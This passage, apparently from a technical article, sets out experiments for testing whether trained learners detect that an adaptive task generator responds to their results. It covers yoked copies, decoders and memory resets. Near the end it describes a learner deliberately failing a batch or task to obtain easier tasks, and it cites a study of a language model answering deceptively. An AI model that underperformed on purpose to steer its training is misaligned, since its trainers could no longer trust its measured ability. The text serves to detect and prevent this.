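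One part of the benchmark simulates 30 working days with 10 to 15 questions a day. Each question comes with the outcome of the previous one, so the agent sees a result and the next task together, which the Adaptive Agent's resets prevented. But difficulty rises with the day number whatever the agent does, so there is no response to discover. If the questions had followed the 0.7/0.3 rule instead, a day of 15 questions would have given the agent 14 pairs of result and next task, enough for typical odds of about 3 to 1. To reach 100 to 1, the agent would have to carry its evidence over several days.

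The skill library isn't designed to hold that evidence. Its writer reads only failed runs, so it gets no record of what followed a success, and it gets the task after a failure only if the agent failed that one too. The agent also retrieves instructions by their similarity to the current task, so it might never retrieve a general remark about the order of tasks. A plain log of every result and the difficulty of the next task would be far more useful for tracking the generator, though it would probably improve the agent's work less.

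Deleting such notes later might not remove all their effects. Xia and colleagues update the weights using runs in which the agent had the skills in its prompt. If a note about the generator influenced the agent's behaviour in those runs, training could encode that behaviour in the weights, and it could persist after the note was deleted.

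## Testing a trained learner and acting on the result

A learner's memory span, inputs and training show whether it could track its generator. Finding out whether it does takes an experiment. The natural choice is a yoked control, in which one copy of the learner works with the live generator and another gets a task sequence recorded earlier. The full procedure has six steps:

1. The tester freezes the learner's weights and makes copies of it.
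2. Some copies work with the live generator. The others work through recorded sequences, so nothing they do affects their next task.
3. At set points in every run, the tester gives each copy the same choice and compares what the copies do.
4. The tester trains a simple classifier to tell from a copy's internal state which source it has been facing.
5. The tester repeats the comparison with working memory cleared after every task.
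6. The tester repeats it again with a generator that stops adapting halfway through.

### Why the weights should stay fixed

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a yoked design to agents that were still training. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the active animal developed adequate vision. In the 2021 study, an active agent played Atari games while a passive agent trained on the same experience in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn the games properly. In a stricter version, the passive agent started with the weights of a trained active agent and learned from that agent's play. Its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

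Ostrovski and colleagues' main explanation is that a network tends to misjudge actions that rarely appear in its data. An active agent that overrates an action will try it and discover the mistake, which a passive agent never does. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses the same design for agents that learn a model of their environment.

A copy that works through recorded tasks still makes its own attempts, so this problem would affect it less. Freezing the weights still rules out another error, because if both copies kept training, one might learn better than the other, and the tester could mistake that for tracking.

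Using copies also answers part of an old objection from psychology. Critics of yoked controls argue that chance differences between paired animals can produce a systematic difference between the two groups, even if control over events has no effect. Copies of one network have no such differences. Results still vary by chance from run to run, so the tester needs many pairs.

### How a recording can look responsive

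Suppose half the mazes at every difficulty contain a kind of dead end that the learner always fails, and it solves all the others. Copy A works with the live 0.7/0.3 generator, and the tester then gives the same mazes to copy B. Both copies solve the same mazes, so their records are identical, with harder mazes following 70 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures. An observer who saw only B's record and didn't know about the dead ends would typically reach odds of 100 to 1 after 56 mazes that the generator was responding to B, although B's results had no effect on which mazes it received.

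The tester would find no difference between A and B, even if the learner tracked its generator perfectly. A tester who looked only at B might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the learner acts as if there were responses when there are none.

Real copies agree less often, because they choose some of their actions at random. If each copy succeeds half the time and B's result matches A's on a fraction *a* of the tasks, the probability that B gets a harder task after a success is 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*).

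| Tasks on which A and B get the same result | Chance of a harder task after B's success / failure | Tasks for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 / 0.3 | 56 |
| 90% | 0.66 / 0.34 | 88 |
| 75% | 0.6 / 0.4 | 229 |
| 60% | 0.54 / 0.46 | 1,440 |
| 50% | 0.5 / 0.5 | No number suffices |

One remedy is to record the sequence from a learner of different skill. Suppose a stronger learner solves 90 per cent of the mazes, including every maze that B solves. When B succeeds, the stronger learner has also succeeded, so the chance of a harder maze is 0.7. When B fails, the stronger learner has succeeded four times in five, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. B would now need about 1,290 mazes to reach 100 to 1, so the false pattern is much weaker but remains. The recording also has more steps up in difficulty: 66 per cent of its mazes are harder than the one before, compared with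 50 per cent for the live copy. The copies might therefore behave differently only because their tasks differ.

Randomly imposed failures work better. The tester chooses tasks that the learner almost always solves, tosses a coin before each attempt and, on tails, makes the attempt fail, for instance by ending it early. In a live run, harder tasks follow 70 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, as before. In a recorded run, they follow half of the successes and half of the failures, because the run's coin tosses are independent of those behind the recording. Both copies of the learner get the same mix of results and the same mix of tasks, and only the link between results and tasks differs. The imposed failures have to resemble ordinary ones, because a learner that recognised an interruption might not count it as a result.

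### What to compare in the copies' behaviour

Scores are the easiest to compare, but they can differ for reasons unrelated to tracking. In *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction*, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) simulated two identical agents on a line, each with a touch sensor and a three-node network. An evolutionary algorithm selected pairs that travelled far from their starting point while staying in contact. The best agents averaged a score of 268 with a live partner, but only 19 when one of them was paired with a recording of its partner's most successful run.

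Selection had not rewarded the agents for detecting a recording. A live partner moved away slightly after each contact, which kept the pair in a regular rhythm. The recording didn't make this adjustment, so contacts accumulated until the live agent lost its partner and headed the other way. Froese and Di Paolo conclude that the breakdown can't be reduced to an agent's ability to detect whether its partner responds. They suggest allowing for the same effect when explaining a well-known experiment in which two-month-olds became distressed or withdrawn when a playback replaced live video of their mothers.

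A live task generator can steady a learner's performance in a similar way. If a copy of the learner starts doing badly, the live generator sends it easier tasks, while the recording doesn't adjust. The copy with the live generator then scores higher, even if it has no record of the generator's behaviour.

Predictions are more informative. The tester can ask a language model whether its next task will be harder, or let a game-playing agent choose between equipment for harder or easier mazes. When coin tosses decide the failures, a learner that tracked the 0.7/0.3 generator perfectly would be right 70 per cent of the time in live runs and 50 per cent in recorded ones. With about 170 predictions from each kind of run, the tester would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 1 per cent level, provided the copies had already seen enough tasks. If the learner were right only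 55 per cent of the time in live runs, the tester would need about 3,000 from each.

The tester can also write the record instead of waiting for one. Run and Ding recommend paired tests, in which two records are identical except for the feature under test. They measure the effect with a context-contrast score,

Δ(*o*; *C*, *C′*) = *D*(π(· | *o*, *C*), π(· | *o*, *C′*)),

where *o* is the current observation, *C* and *C′* are the two records, and *D* is a distance between the resulting action probabilities. They add that a large distance isn't enough. The change in behaviour must also be an improvement, given what the record shows.

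For a task generator, one record might contain 100 results, each followed by a task, with a harder task after 35 of the 50 successes and 15 of the 50 failures. The other would have the same tasks in the same order and the same number of successes, but a harder task would follow 25 successes and 25 failures. The tester only needs to change 20 results, replacing each attempt with a different recorded attempt at the same task. An attention-based agent can read the edited record directly, but a recurrent agent has to process it from the beginning to build up its state.

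### Decoding the source from internal state

A learner may have information about its generator that doesn't show in its choices. To look for it, the tester saves the internal states of many copies and trains a classifier, or decoder, to label each state "live" or "recorded". The tester should train the decoder on some runs and test it on others, because states from a single run resemble one another and a decoder tested on familiar runs could succeed by recognising the run.

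A linear decoder, which only adds up weighted values from the state, is a good choice here. With coin-tossed failures, successes and harder tasks are each equally common in live and recorded runs, so a linear decoder can't use a plain list of results and difficulties to distinguish the runs. It can do so only if the state contains a value that already combines results with difficulties, such as a count of how often harder tasks followed successes. A more powerful decoder could compute the link from the list, so its success would show less about what the learner had computed. Even an untrained network mixes its inputs, and some of the mixtures may happen to be useful. Running the same decoder on a copy of the learner with random weights shows how much of the decoder's accuracy comes from such mixtures.

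A decoder can also succeed by reading something that is only correlated with the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained decoders to predict whether a state from a language model's chain of reasoning would work when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a decoder could do well by recognising a state's position. Control decoders, trained with the labels shuffled among states from the same position, could learn only about position. All 50 of the main decoders beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect decoder scores 1. In a generator test, the tester would train the control with labels shuffled among states saved after the same number of tasks, so that reading elapsed time would give the main decoder no advantage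 over it.

A decoder that passes these checks shows that the state contains information about the source, but not that the learner uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, notes that a network can retain information from earlier processing that its later steps never access.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a decoder relies on differ from those that affect a model's answers. They instructed a Gemma language model to answer "true" or "false" deceptively to factual statements. A known linear decoder could read a signal related to truth from the model's activations. They split those activations into thousands of separate features and ranked the features twice, by how strongly the decoder relied on them and by how strongly they affected the answer. Only 2 of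 the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both changed the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the decoder relied on changed the answer on 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it on 1 per cent.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, decoders could read the count from parts of the network that no longer affected its answer. In the middle layers, changing some parts altered the answer even though decoders found little information about the count there. If a decoder fails to find information about the task generator, that is therefore weak evidence that the learner has no such information.

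To test whether the learner uses what its state holds about the record, the tester can take the state of a copy that has just read the responsive record and put it into a copy that has read the other one. If the second copy's predictions change to match the first's, something in the state that depends on the record affects its behaviour. The two records should differ only in the 20 edited results, because the transplant carries over everything else in the state too. With a recurrent agent, the tester should look for the effect immediately, since small changes to its state may soon fade.

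A designer who worries that a learner will exploit its task generator can wait for evidence that the learner uses information about the generator before acting. If the designer wants the learner to have no such information, a successful decoder is enough reason to act, because later training could teach the learner to use what its state already contains.

### Clearing memory and switching off adaptation

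If the difference between live and recorded runs disappears when the tester clears working memory after every task, the difference depended on information in working memory. If the difference remains, the copies must be getting that information from somewhere else, such as the current task, a score on the screen or a file they wrote earlier. Clearing can also disrupt a learner that has never started a task with an empty memory, so the tester should compare the size of the live-recorded difference with and without clearing, and ignore the overall drop in performance. Run and Ding recommend stating the reset rule for every environment in a test and whether similar changes occurred in training.

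Switching off the adaptation shows whether a copy's behaviour depends on the generator's current response to its results. Khan and colleagues ran a similar test when they stopped Shaper's co-player from learning. After the switch, the generator should still send harder tasks half the time, so that only the link to the results changes. The run also has to continue long enough for the earlier evidence of a response to fade. After 100 tasks with the 0.7/0.3 generator, an ideal observer typically has odds of about 3,700 to 1 in favour of a response. Once a fair coin takes over, the evidence falls by about 0.087 nats per task, and the odds take another 94 tasks to return to even. An observer that remembers only the last 60 tasks returns to even odds in about 29.

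A copy that still expects a response 50 tasks after the switch may therefore be tracking the generator as well as its evidence allows. Comparing it with a copy whose record starts at the switch shows how the learner behaves without old evidence. This second copy corresponds to one of the controls that Run and Ding suggest.

### Other false positives and false negatives

Differences in visible difficulty often cause false positives. A live generator keeps tasks close to the learner's limit, while a recording from another learner may be too easy or too hard. If live copies are working on ten-wall mazes and recorded ones on thirteen-wall mazes, their choices and internal states will differ whether or not they have detected any response from the generator. Li and colleagues also found that the repeating loops in recurrent agents' states varied in shape with the task and the agent's behaviour,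 so a decoder could easily detect either of these instead. Giving all copies the same task just before saving their states helps, as long as their earlier tasks also had the same mix of difficulties.

In recorded runs, the score display should show the copy's own results. If it shows the score from the original run, a copy may solve a maze and see it marked as failed, and that one contradiction could be enough for it to identify the recording. Timing can also reveal the recording, because a live generator may need several seconds to choose a task, while a recorded task arrives at once.

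A tester can check for all such leaks by replacing the adaptive generator with a live random sampler and comparing it with recordings of the same sampler. Neither responds to the learner, so any difference between them must come from the test itself.

A test can also give a false negative because the run contains too few tasks or too few failures, though the tester can impose failures. Or the learner may have had no incentive in training to use a record of earlier tasks. To check this, the tester can train another copy with a reward for predicting its next task. If that copy succeeds, the learner's memory is large enough, and the original probably lacked the incentive. If the copy also fails, the generator's response may be too weak, the memory too short or the extra training inadequate, so the tester can conclude little about incentives from the original's failure.

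A negative result is more useful when the report also says what the test could have detected. After a negative result on 170 predictions, a tester can be fairly sure that the learner doesn't track the 0.7/0.3 generator perfectly, but could easily have missed an advantage of five percentage points.

### Design choices that prevent tracking

A designer who wants to prevent tracking can remove any one of the things it requires.

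| Change | What it removes | Cost in learning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear memory between tasks | A record that spans several tasks | Little for a learner trained with resets, more for one that carries over skills or notes | Displays, saved files and traces in the weights |
| Shuffle tasks within batches | The link between a result and the next task | The generator reacts up to a batch late | Comparisons between whole batches |
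| Delay the response | Results still in memory when the response arrives | Tasks fit the learner's earlier ability | Notes and recurrent states that last longer than the delay |
| Hide scores | The learner's own results | None for the generator's private score, severe for the reward | Judging success from the surroundings |
| Use a prerecorded curriculum | The response itself | Depends on how similar the recorded learner was | Tasks that only appear to respond |

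**Clearing memory** between tasks is the most direct option. The Adaptive Agent needed no change for this, because its training already did it. An agent like MetaClaw, which improves by writing instructions for its later tasks, would lose that benefit. The reset has to cover everything that persists after a task, including files and the positions of objects the learner has moved. It also comes too late if the generator adapts within a task, as the model that sets SIMA 2's tasks can.

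Shuffling slows detection roughly in proportion to batch size. Suppose the generator sends tasks in batches of 50 and sets the chance of a hard task to 0.3 plus 0.4 times the learner's success rate on the previous batch. If the learner succeeds half the time, its success rate varies by about 7 percentage points from batch to batch, which moves the chance of a hard task by about 3 points. An ideal observer gains about 0.08 nats of evidence per batch, so it needs about 58 batches, or 2,900 tasks, to reach odds of 100 to 1.

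A learner could get around shuffling by failing a whole batch on purpose. The chance of a hard task would then fall to 0.3 for the next 50 tasks, and that single batch would give about 4.1 nats of evidence, or odds of about 60 to 1. Shuffling therefore works much better against a learner that only observes than against one that has learned to experiment.

**Delaying the response** prevents a learner with a limited window from tracking the generator once the delay exceeds its memory span. A recurrent agent that the training program never resets could still track it, but with a delay of 1,000 tasks, it would have to store the last 1,000 results in order. That takes 1,000 bits, compared with about 24 for the four counts needed when the response is immediate. The agent would also have to learn which of those results matters. Delay also makes the tasks too easy for a learner that is improving,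 and the faster it improves, the larger the gap. If it learns to handle one more wall every 500 mazes, a delay of 1,000 mazes makes each maze two walls too easy. A designer could add the expected improvement to the difficulty, though the estimate might be wrong.

Hiding only the scores that the generator calculates, such as a replay score, does the learner little harm. Hiding the reward as well would prevent an in-context meta-learner from adapting within a task, as it did in Wang and colleagues' lever-pulling tests. A learner can often see whether it reached the goal, but detection would be slower if it judged its results unreliably.

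**A prerecorded curriculum** may reduce performance surprisingly little compared with a live one. Portelas, Hofmann and Oudeyer (2020), in *Trying AGAIN instead of Trying Longer*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross tracks with stumps of varying height and spacing. Their live generator favoured the kinds of track on which the robot's results were changing fastest. They recorded its choices over a first run, kept only the kinds of track on which the robot had made clear progress, and trained a new robot from scratch on those. The table shows the percentage of test tracks each robot mastered. Total training time, including the first run, was the same in every row.

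| Source of tracks | Normal legs | Short legs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| Live adaptive generator | 38.6 | 10.2 |
| Recording, at its original pace | 43.5 | 13.5 |
| Recording, without any order | 44.3 | 14.5 |

The recordings did better than the live generator, although the differences for the short-legged robot weren't statistically significant. The new robot had the same body and learning algorithm as the first, and the recording left out tracks that had taught the first robot little. The results therefore don't show that an unedited recording would work as well, or that a recording would suit a learner with a different body or algorithm. Portelas and colleagues warn that a recording can stop matching the new learner's progress.

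Portelas, Romac and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning*, tested recordings on robots with different bodies. Some walked on two legs and found gates near the ground easiest, while others climbed with two arms and found gates near the roof easiest. A recording from a robot with similar early test results worked better than one chosen at random. Robots mastered 41 per cent of the test tasks when a suitable recording was combined with live adaptation, against 31 per cent with live adaptation alone. The combination also did better than the recording alone, even though the recording was already partly adaptive, because the robot's rewards determined when it moved on to the next stage. Some live adaptation therefore seems worth keeping when learners vary.

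An exact recording from a near-identical learner also brings back the problem with copies A and B. The new learner will succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so harder tasks will still tend to follow its successes. It could correctly suspect that something once chose the tasks based on results like its own, but it could also conclude, wrongly, that the tasks are responding to it. Drawing the recorded tasks in random order removes this pattern, and in the stump test the unordered version did as well as the ordered one. The mix of tasks would still show that something had selected them for a learner of about this ability.

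None of these changes stops training from leaving traces of an adaptive curriculum in the weights. The only way to prevent new traces is to use a curriculum that doesn't respond to the learner.

### Design choices that allow tracking

A designer who wants the learner to track its generator needs to make the opposite choices and train it with varied generators and rewards that count over several tasks. If the learner is a language model, the designer could instead describe the rule in its prompt. This takes much less work, but a learner that relies on the description may not detect when the rule changes.

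A learner rewarded for its performance across several tasks also has a reason to fail on purpose if failure brings easier tasks. The yoked design can test for this. The tester gives all copies of the learner the same first task, but truthfully tells some that their results will affect their next tasks and others that the sequence is fixed. If the first group fails this task more often, the learner is probably trying to influence which tasks come next.
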